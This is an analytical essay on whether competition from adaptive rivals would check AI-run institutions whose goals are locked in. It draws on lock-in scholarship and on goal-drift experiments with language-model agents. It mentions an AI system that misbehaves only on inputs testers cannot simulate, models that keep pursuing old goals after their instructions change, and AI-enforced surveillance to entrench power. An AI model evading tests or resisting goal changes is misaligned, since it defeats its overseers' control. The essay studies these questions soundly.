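# External competition as a check on locked-in AI institutions

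## What a locked-in AI institution is, and what would count as a check on it

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in means that some important feature of society, such as who holds power, which ideology prevails or what the powerful are trying to bring about, becomes fixed for a very long time. Past rulers have wanted this and failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, until foreign armies ended it. Artificial intelligence could prevent failures like Akhenaten's, since software need not die. But an institution that AI has made stable internally may still face foreign armies and competitors, and it is an open question whether these rivals would destroy it, change it or merely outgrow it.

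A locked-in AI institution is a firm, state or other body in which AI systems do the essential work and keep pursuing the same goals indefinitely. Essential work is whatever the body could not survive without, such as command of the armed forces, policing, administration and energy supply in a state, or design, production, sales and finance in a firm. The goals that stay the same are final goals, the things the institution is ultimately for. This property is called value stability. A value-stable institution may gain knowledge, change its methods and even replace its AI models with better ones, so long as the new models pursue the same final goals. For example, a state founded to keep one religion in force can replace its tanks with drones and remain value-stable. An adaptive rival is a competitor that is free to change its goals as well as its methods.

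*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that someone could build such an institution. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, as AI that matches or beats any given person at every task and costs no more. It defines lock-in by probability, saying that a feature locks in when real uncertainty about its long-run course gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in by ability, as the point at which key features of a civilisation become almost impossible to change. The probabilistic definition works better for questions about competition, because an institution can last even when rivals could topple it, for example if they have no reason to try.

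### Why AI staff could keep the goals fixed

Human institutions pass on their goals in words, which can't cover every case. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem created by modern technology, because they did not write enough down. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that with AGI, an institution could store a mind as well as a text. Its founders could spend a long time going over edge cases with an AI system until it gave the answers they wanted, and the institution could then keep that system unchanged for as long as it had working computers.

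Digital error correction makes "unchanged" a realistic description. Suppose each stored copy of a file has a one in a hundred chance, over some period, of being damaged at a particular spot, independently of the other copies. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong reading falls to about three in ten thousand. With five copies it is about one in a hundred thousand, and it keeps falling exponentially as the institution adds more. More efficient codes give the same protection with much less storage. Computation can be protected in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and carrying forward the most common result. The extra hardware this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

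Bits may not fail independently, since a meteorite would destroy every bit in a building at once. To guard against this, the institution keeps copies of everything it would need to rebuild itself, spread across many places on Earth. Only worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action then remain as threats.

AI systems also do not age, so an institution that runs on them does not face succession. It is unclear how much this would help the institution last. The economist Bryan Caplan attributes most of the ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China to succession, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer. Loyalty may help more. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join in or look away, which AI systems that shared the institution's goals would not do.

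None of this stops learning from changing an AI system's priorities, and the system has to learn to be useful. Even if it stores its data and runs its programs without error, it can have different priorities after ten years' work, much as a person does. In humans, values seem to be mixed up with heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and the same may be true of AI.

As a remedy, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that when a hard or high-stakes case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of an AI system in its founding state, briefs it on the case and asks for its judgment. The institution can also start several copies, brief them differently and have them debate the case, so that no single briefing decides the answer. MacAskill (2025), in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, compares this with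 summoning the framers of the US Constitution instead of relying on a Supreme Court to interpret their text. Everyday work would go to specialised systems, which the institution could often reset to a well-tested state. Where a job needed a long memory, supervisors with less exposure to the material would check the output.

Majority votes among such copies correct drift that is effectively random, but not drift that pushes every copy the same way, such as when every well-informed copy is persuaded by an argument that undermines the founding goals. A conservative institution could respond more crudely, by keeping its systems away from the argument or, at the extreme, by halting philosophy or technological progress altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this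 than of the points about storage, since they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

### What the argument assumes about outsiders

Their overall case consists of three claims, all conditional on AGI:

1. It will be possible to preserve highly detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, it will be feasible to develop AGI-based institutions that very probably pursue such values, competently and faithfully, "until an external source stops them" or until the values themselves call for stopping.
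3. Suppose that most of the world's powers, by a wide margin in both wealth and arms, jointly founded such an institution and equipped it to fend off outside threats. It could then keep to its agenda for millions of years at the least, and perhaps for trillions.

These are claims about what is feasible, not forecasts that anyone will do it. The claim about faithful pursuit applies to an institution of any size, but only while outsiders leave it alone. The claim about millions of years doesn't depend on outsiders leaving the institution alone, but it applies only to one that most of the world's powers have backed.

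The "dominant institution" they have in mind has uncontested military and economic superiority over all others together. It could run loyal AI systems that far outnumber both humans and disloyal machines and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight graphics chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and the authors expect prices to fall. The institution would probably need to do much less than watch everyone. It would only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a competing institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle uninhabited parts of space. This argument is fairly convincing if we assume the institution already has that superiority.

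Dominance also matters to the argument in less obvious ways. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only a relatively simple version of alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. This is partly because a dominant institution can forbid unaligned AI. Its own systems then need not match the best that anyone could build, and it can use very inefficient methods to inspect them. New technology has favoured some values over others in the past, as farming favoured hierarchy, but they think no invention would give a powerless faction enough of an advantage over an already dominant coalition. They are especially confident about millions of years of stability on Earth because a civilisation willing to stagnate completely, giving up growth and technological progress, can quite easily avoid changes of value.

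If an institution with rivals chooses not to use a kind of AI that it cannot control, its competitors may use that AI anyway, and they will keep growing if it stops.

The argument therefore leaves open the case of an institution that is internally stable but not dominant, which might be a large company, a middling country, or a superpower with one equal. MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power as separate mechanisms that could set the course of the future for a very long time. That fits the idea that AI could fix an institution's goals without giving it control of the world, though it does not show that such an institution would last.

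### Singletons, and other ways out of competition

A singleton is the opposite extreme from a world of rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everybody accepts and enforces. It could arise through dominance, but states of equal strength could also form one by binding agreement.

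Bostrom also describes checks that a bad singleton would not face. In a world of many states, when one stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. A locked-in institution with rivals faces all of these checks in principle, but some of them depend on how human beings respond. Loyal AI staff would not emigrate, and a richer neighbour might teach them better methods without changing what they use the methods for.

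An institution might be able to escape its rivals for good without becoming a singleton. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that humanity could take control of its own evolution only by developing a singleton. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. As a possible precedent for defence, Assadi cites the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, whom farming peoples could not displace before ships could reach them. Bostrom's idea of a singleton is broad enough to include a good deal of coordination, so the main difference between the two accounts is defence. Both are about the direction of a whole civilisation. An institution that only wants to keep control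 of its own domain needs less, perhaps only a strong enough defence to hold it.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, reviewed what has kept past societies changing and found competition the hardest to remove. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks technology could plausibly remove ageing, generational turnover, disorder and natural disasters as sources of instability, but governments with complete control at home could still attack one another. He thinks even this competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI turned a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of technology, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that competition would ever end completely. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects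 that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That is too far off to be a useful check on a particular institution.

The reason to set aside superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, is that it could give one actor a lead worth several centuries. If only one actor had it, the contest might be over before any difference in flexibility could affect the outcome. When several rivals all have human-level AI, competition has time to act. The boundary is not clean, since enough copies of human-level AI doing research could also open up a large lead. But lock-in seems to need only human-level AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume no more than that, on the grounds that people understand it better and that superintelligence does not seem important to their arguments.

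### Removed, converted or outgrown

Rivals can remove a locked-in institution, convert it so that it survives with different goals, or outgrow it so that it survives with the same goals but a smaller share of the market, or of the world's wealth and power. In Assadi's account, the spread of farming involved something like all three. Farming drew more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers gradually had to migrate, die or take up farming.

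Removing a locked-in institution ends the lock-in, and so does converting it to different goals. Conversion is easy to misjudge because a change of policy under pressure can look like a change of goals. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, and its government adopted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. This was conversion if the rulers had valued the absence of guns for its own sake, but not if the ban was only a means to order and independence. An institution with stable values will readily drop a failing method, and an observer who mistakes this for a change of goals will wrongly credit competition with ending the lock-in.

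Real conversion probably requires someone with access to the AI systems: a conqueror, a buyer, or human owners who have kept the right to amend the goals. Founders may also deliberately allow some kinds of change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An institution facing destruction might also accept a partial rewrite of its goals to keep some of them.

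When rivals outgrow a locked-in institution, it stays locked in but has less influence on the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term "global value lock-in" for a situation in which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to leave it. An institution with dwindling influence cannot bring that about. Outgrowing might therefore be a sufficient check for somebody worried about the future of the whole world, but not for somebody living under the institution. It can also be a step towards removing the institution, if the rivals become so strong that they would lose little by attacking. How soon they become that strong depends on the growth gap, the difference between a rival's yearly growth rate and the institution's.

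The checks on a locked-in AI institution depend heavily on its setting. Suppose a firm makes medical devices in a market anyone can enter. AI systems do all its work, and its founders have fixed its goals, which are to supply poor countries at cost, never sell to an army, and stay in business so it can keep doing both. Its customers can leave, its creditors can call in their loans, and a government can enforce those debts. A run of bad years could put it out of business without any violence. A takeover could change its goals if the buyer acquired the right to rewrite its systems.

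The other is a medium-sized country with nuclear weapons, whose ministries, army and police consist of AI systems committed to keeping one religion in force on its territory. No bankruptcy court has power over it. Anyone who invades it or tries to rewrite its systems by force risks nuclear retaliation, so it may survive even if it falls far behind other countries. On the face of it, the firm's main danger is removal, while other countries will most likely outgrow the state.

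Anyone judging whether competition would check either of them has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Do fixed goals make the institution slower to adapt at all? If it can copy every useful method its rivals find, there may be no growth gap for competition to act on.
2. If there is a gap, how long does a given yearly difference take to become a loss of ground that matters?
3. For the firm, how reliably do markets drive out laggards, and how often do they let them linger?
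4. For the state, how often does rivalry destroy or transform the weaker side, and how far do nuclear weapons change that?
5. How large a lead would let one side, whether the institution or a rival, end the contest for good?
6. Could the rivals end it by agreement instead, perhaps through a treaty that AI systems enforce?
7. What would take the institution's place? The successor might have goals just as fixed. Or competition might carry the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, which Assadi calls an evolutionary future.

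## Judging whether fixed goals make an institution slower to adapt

A firm or state that wants to last can freeze its final goals, its methods, and the AI models that do its work. Lock-in requires only that the goals stay constant, but founders may be tempted to freeze the methods and models too, because each new method or model might shift the goals. How far a locked-in institution lags behind its rivals probably depends less on its goals than on how much else it freezes to protect them.

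### Goals, methods and models

If a competitor of the medical-device firm finds a cheaper way to sterilise its products, the firm can adopt it at once, because nothing in its goals bears on sterilisation. Most of what rivals learn is similar. Better logistics, accounting or chip design will serve almost any goal, so an institution can copy the method and use the gains for its own ends. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this strategy-stealing.

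The locked-in firm cannot copy everything its rivals do. Suppose army contracts become the most profitable part of the market. An adaptive rival can take them, but the locked-in firm is forbidden to sell to armies and loses the revenue. This cost varies greatly with the content of the goals. A firm whose one fixed goal was to maximise its own profit would hardly ever face it. The state committed to keeping one religion in force might face it often, if the religion forbids kinds of work, study or trade that make other countries rich. Fixing the goals makes this worse, because the institution cannot drop a commitment that has become more expensive.

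Some useful learning might also disturb the goals, unless designers can store them separately from everything else the AI system knows, for example as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that when goals depend on other concepts, as most do, learning can change what those concepts mean to the system. For example, an AI system whose job is to keep a religion in force needs some idea of what counts as the same religion. After studying how the creed grew out of earlier ones, it might interpret the same instruction as permitting things the founders would have abhorred. Researchers call this problem an ontological crisis. It would mostly slow an institution down in fields that touch its central concepts, which for the religious state include history and theology but not metallurgy.

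Freezing the model puts an institution at a much greater disadvantage than fixing only its goals. It does help with testing, which works best when the testers are at least as capable as the system, because they can then spot any flaw that would let it work out that it is being tested. An institution that never improves its AI never has to test a system more capable than its testers. But it also gives up every general improvement in AI, and leading models rarely stay ahead for long. A rival that upgrades its model gets better at design, planning and research all at once.

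A state that bans risky research loses whatever benefits the research would have brought. The religious state might lose almost nothing by stopping work on some branches of moral philosophy, but stopping work on AI or weapons could be ruinous if it has enemies.

Human organisations are also slow to change because of what sociologists call structural inertia, which includes sunk investment and internal politics. Few of its causes involve final goals, and an institution with AI staff might avoid some of them. A locked-in institution could therefore adapt faster than any human organisation does now and still lose ground to an adaptive rival that also runs on AI.

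### Shulman and Hanson on copies that share goals

More than a decade before he co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that stable goals would be an advantage. The workers in his argument are whole brain emulations, software models detailed enough to behave as particular human brains do. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Most of the argument also applies to any AI worker that its owner can copy and delete.

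One gain comes from copying workers at their best. People's productivity varies a lot with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and they do no work while asleep. A superorganism would save each worker's state regularly and start a copy from the moment of peak performance whenever a short task came up. It would delete the copy when the task was done and give the hardware to a fresh one. For a longer job, one copy would first learn what the job required, and the group would then save its state and divide the remaining work among short-lived copies of it. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

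That gain comes only once. Shulman expected more from experiments on training, whose results accumulate. The group could put thousands or millions of copies of one worker through different courses of education, make the best performer the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could use the same method to test software changes that imitate drugs or neurosurgery. Most of these changes would damage the worker, but that matters little if the group can discard its failures. Some discoveries would work only on the mind they came from, and the more common this was, the further ahead a group built from one mind would get.

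The same methods produce workers with known motives. Every copy of a saved state starts with the same loyalties, which the group can check by testing that state exhaustively, staging situations for it and inspecting its software. Copies' values might change as their experiences diverged, so members would agree to be deleted after a limited time. Such a group could cooperate without courts. For example, it could develop an improved worker and limit the number of copies to earn the full profit, whereas an ordinary developer would need patents and police to stop piracy.

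Shulman then argued that competition would select for these groups. Owners would keep making copies until an emulation's wage fell to the cost of running it. At that point a lineage with even a modest advantage in productivity could outbid the others for hardware, and the others could no longer pay to keep running. A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman assumed an economy that might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed them could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Superorganisms would also accept losses in war that other societies would not. In his example, a first strike destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism would replace its losses by building new hardware and filling it with copies.

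Shulman had drawn on Robin Hanson's work about emulation economies, and Hanson replied in a 2011 Overcoming Bias post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He doubted both the general claim that evolution tends to produce superorganisms and the more specific claim that emulations make them especially easy and rewarding to create.

On the general claim, he observed that successful systems do enforce shared values, but mostly on small scales. Values are more uniform within one animal's brain than across its species, and within a firm than across a nation. He suspected Shulman of picturing a mind's values as a small file that takes very little effort to copy into every part of a large system. In a large mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may then develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.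 Shared values also do not guarantee good coordination, which depends on many other things.

He also thought that relying on a single version of a worker would greatly reduce innovation. When copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An employer who insists on a single version has to pick the one that does best on average, and it may be much worse at each job than a specialist would be. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so selecting further for loyalty might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

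Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could easily provide most of the coordination gains. Farmers who could not get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without any shared loyalty. An emulation could agree to terms before its life began, including that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Society would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of one person from robbing or enslaving copies of another, and could extend them to dealings among copies of the same person with little extra effort. He later added a note granting that there would be a natural scale of training, at which all the workers in some range of tasks were copies of one intensely trained emulation. These copies would find it easier to coordinate on values, but he saw no particular reason for this to lead to much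 more coordination on larger scales.

Shulman's argument holds only if most valuable work can be split into pieces that a copy can finish before its values change, or if a worker can be trained for longer without changing its loyalties. The benefits of a common template must also exceed what specialists lose by conforming to it. Hanson's argument requires that values and skills be hard to separate, that specialisation bring large gains, and that the law be strong enough to enforce contracts among copies. The last condition fits a firm better than a state, because a government cannot rely on contract law to keep its own army and police loyal.

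Even if Shulman is right, his argument doesn't quite support fixed goals. He compares loyal copies with self-interested individuals, but a locked-in institution may face rivals whose AI staff are just as uniform and loyal as its own. The owners of such a rival could change the goals of all its staff from one year to the next and still benefit from peak-state copies, mass experiments and internal trust. These gains come from staff sharing goals at any one time, not from keeping those goals fixed. I think the argument still shows that resetting workers to a saved state can raise productivity as well as protect the goals.

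Hanson's objection bears more directly on how fast an institution adapts. If goals and skills are entangled, an institution that keeps its goals fixed must also hold back some of its skills. His worry about merging may be weaker for present-day AI than for emulations, since a developer can train one neural network on the records of many copies' work. But the goals could also shift during that retraining.

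### Goal drift in language-model agents

Experiments on current AI agents give some indication of how well goals hold while a system works. These agents are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, usually with a goal set by a written instruction called the system prompt. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Simulated emails and news stories then pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. The researchers ran each test for 30 simulated quarters and repeated it with 20 random seeds.

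The drift score compares the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal when it was under pressure and when it was not. Zero means no drift and one means complete drift. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other goal significantly reduced drift in every case.

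In a harder test, the agent had to temporarily pursue profit as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, the purchases made by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted, even after 64 quarters of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to leave the old shares unsold than to buy the wrong new ones.

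The agents probably drifted because they copied their own past behaviour. When the experimenters replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of filler, most of the drift disappeared, so the phase's length alone does not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the amount of random text. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

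If this explanation of drift is right, an agent can look loyal to its goal because it keeps repeating what it did before. When circumstances change and the goal requires something new, the habit works against it. When agents had explicit instructions, drift in these experiments was largely a failure to adapt, and fixing it would make an institution both more stable and quicker to change its methods.

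*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on newer models, with ten seeds each. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or close to zero drift. When newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, along with the record of its drift, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. After a long goal-switching record, most models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones. Results were better in a second setting, where the agent had to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, perhaps because sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity. This suggests that an institution replacing its models should check the records it hands over as well as the new models.

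Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept a new goal. After 15 quarters of profit-seeking, they rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. A rival that is free to change its goals therefore benefits less from that freedom if its AI agents keep pursuing the old ones.

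Models also have values from their training, which may conflict with the goal in their instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming requests in a row, with ten runs per condition. A standing rule favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and comments in the code gave reasons for the opposite. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. It followed the rule much better when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments stressed the usefulness of the data. The tests covered only a few safety-related values, in small codebases with somewhat contrived choices, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

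These results partly support Hanson. An institution could not rely on instructions alone to make a general-purpose model keep to its founding goals over those the model acquired in training. It would probably have to train the founding goals into each new model, which makes changing models more laborious. In the trading simulation, though, several models could pursue either profit or lower emissions almost perfectly, depending on their instructions, so skill at managing a portfolio does not seem to depend on either goal. Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in prompts, so it is unclear how their results apply to goals instilled by training.

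Keeping a written rule in force can take very little text. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary to save space, and the summary may leave out standing rules. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect in 1,323 sessions with seven models. No agent broke a rule that it still had in full view, but after one round of summarising the violation rate was 30%. Putting the rule back after each summary brought the rate down to zero and took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of the text in a typical commercial system's working memory. The agents mostly broke company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, and rarely broke general safety norms. An institution's founding goals may well be closer to the company rules, since they can be specific to that institution.

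### Shops run by AI systems

The trading simulations lasted a few dozen steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, covers a much longer test called Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that go badly wrong, and it rarely recovers from them. These breakdowns are not clearly connected to the model's working memory filling up.

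Andon Labs, the company that built Vending-Bench, then worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, which used a real shop. In the first phase, as Anthropic described it in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

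The shop's purpose stayed the same throughout and its methods did not reliably improve, but the fixed goal was not the obstacle. Anthropic attributed the failures to poor tools, weak memory and a model whose training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent a customer database, a record of what it had paid for each item and better web access. The shop did much better as a result. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened in New York and London. This is a small example of a goal staying the same while the model and methods changed.

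It is hard to tell how much the new models contributed, because Anthropic changed several things at once and its staff were growing tired of pressing the agent for deals. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. So an institution that froze its model could probably still make some progress with better tools and routines.

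Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. Neither agent objected to a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, which US law has banned since 1958, until a member of staff told them about the law. This is a small example of the trouble Hanson expected from uniform copies, since a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the worker will not catch them.

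In 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco, with an AI agent managing human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and a budget of $100,000. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), and people helped it with the lease and permits. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reports that it was down $62,000 after about four months. Rent alone would come to $30,000 over that time. The agent had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired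 its first human worker* (2026), it first had to be reminded of the policy it had written.

The founders were not trying to make money from retail, so the loss is weak evidence about whether AI can run a business. The agent's behavior is more informative. Its one standing instruction was to turn the money into a profitable business, but it repeatedly put pleasing its staff first. None of these systems is human-level AI, and better models may not fail like this. But as long as agents do, work that keeps them on their goals makes a business more competitive.

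### What stability costs to run

Adaptive rivals therefore need considerable stability too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how drift wastes effort in ordinary commercial tasks. An agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs, or a checking agent rejects work that was already good enough, because a temporary subgoal has displaced the overall goal. Any firm with AI staff would pay to prevent this. The only added expense for a locked-in institution is the testing and supervision it does beyond what a well-run rival would do.

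Some of the extra computing is easy to estimate. If decisions important enough for five independent copies take up 2% of an institution's computing when run once, running them five times adds 8% to the total. This removes most random drift.

Resets have almost no downside for short tasks, and by Shulman's argument they may even bring a net benefit. For long tasks they have a major downside, because a reset removes useful knowledge along with any change in values. The institution can pass notes to the fresh copy, but Menon and colleagues' results suggest that notes can also pass on drift.

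Testing shows how a system behaves in situations testers can simulate. Simulating years of experience would take a lot of resources, and testers cannot produce some inputs at all. A disloyal system could wait for one of these inputs before misbehaving. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes covering the situations that testing misses with supervision and with tools that read a system's internal computations. This could also take a lot of resources if the institution had to understand each system in depth.

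Supervision probably slows research more than it slows other work. In the scheme that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman sketch, the institution would run experiments to find the smallest change to a trusted AI system that gives it a necessary skill, then test the changed system thoroughly. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve every insight or design that the AI researcher produced. This protects the institution from a researcher whose values have changed, but research can go only as fast as the less expert copies can follow.

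They also suggest that an institution with complex goals might have a central source interpret those goals and check only that everyone else intends to follow its interpretation. That intention is easier to verify than a complete set of values, and relying on one source stops departments from interpreting the goals differently. However, a local system has to wait whenever it needs to ask the central source, and that source is a single point of failure unless there are several interpreters.

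Overheads like these mostly lower the level of an institution's output. They affect its growth to the extent that they slow research or use up money it would otherwise have invested. Upgrades to the AI itself can have a much larger effect. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, and having several testers with more computing power check each of its decisions. If this took three months longer than a rival's checks, and better AI doubled productivity every year, the institution would always use AI three months older than its rival's and be about 84% as productive. This handicap is serious but constant. If the institution refused to upgrade at all, its productivity relative to the rival's would halve every year.

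The hardest case is an upgrade that makes the AI more productive but also more likely to change its values. Shulman expected competition to force such changes on everyone in a market where a small advantage lets a group expand enormously and a small disadvantage pushes it below subsistence. How often this would happen depends on whether goals can be cleanly separated from skills, the uncertainty that divides him from Hanson. If they can, an institution should usually be able to find a safe version of the same upgrade. If they can't, the best upgrades may often be the risky ones, though nobody has measured how often. A device maker with thin margins might have to accept a risky upgrade within months or go out of business, but a state that nobody can safely invade could refuse for decades and grow more slowly than its neighbours.

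## Working out how fast a slower-growing institution loses ground

An institution that upgrades its AI after a fixed delay need not lose more ground each year, but one that grows more slowly than its rivals does. An institution's long-run share therefore depends on whether its goals keep it growing more slowly than its rivals year after year. Work on AI and work in economics both suggest that many goals would not. Where growth rates do differ, a short formula gives the time the difference takes to matter.

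### Whether the content of the goals costs growth

The main reason to expect no gap is strategy-stealing, or copying whatever works for rivals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies this idea to a contest between people and unaligned AI systems. Suppose the AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. People could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems, and each group could copy the AI systems' methods of gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so people would keep about 99% of the total. This works only if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, people with similar resources have an analogous one that gains about as much influence for whatever they turn out to want.

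The argument also applies to a locked-in institution, which has one advantage over Christiano's groups. It already knows what it wants in the long run, whereas those groups need influence they can put to any use because people do not yet know what they want. But the symmetry holds only between actors of equal size. A firm with 1% of a market cannot copy a strategy that is profitable only for a firm with half of it, such as building an enormous factory.

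Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail, one of which is that alignment may be hard. An actor can copy a strategy that relies on very capable AI only if it can make equally capable AI pursue its own goals. If that is harder than building capable AI with no particular goals, actors who care little which goals their AI pursues will gain on those who care more. A locked-in institution cares a great deal, so risky upgrades are its hardest case.

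Some actors also care less about the future than others and invest less in influencing it. Christiano regards this as a one-time disadvantage. He counts only the part of each actor's preferences that concerns the long term, so an actor who cares less about the future starts with a smaller stake, which then grows as fast as anyone else's. Whether this is right for a locked-in institution depends on how its goals make it spend. Suppose it has 20% of the world's wealth and its goals require it to spend half of that on a monument. Its share drops to 11% and stays there if it reinvests everything afterward. If its goals instead require it to spend a fixed part of its income every year, it grows more slowly for as long as it keeps those goals.

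In the discussion beneath the post, a critic objected that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that they would not have to, because the AI they deployed would know as much as unaligned AI does about which resources are useful. This reply works for an institution with up-to-date AI, but not for one that has frozen its models. An actor can also understand a strategy and still reject it. Shulman's superorganisms, for example, would accept losses in war that a state whose purpose is to protect living people could not accept.

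Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) argues that human-level AI could make shares of wealth far more durable than they have ever been. It starts from a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. If everyone reinvested everything, each set of values would keep its share as the world grew. If some spent part of their resources on other things, their share would shrink until very patient values held nearly everything.

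History has not followed this pattern, since the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the present. Christiano attributes the difference mostly to people being the most important resource, because nobody can own them from one generation to the next. Children do not reliably share their parents' values. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's output, because most output goes to wages. Governments also tax or confiscate large fortunes, and when owners die, the managers who take over have slightly different values.

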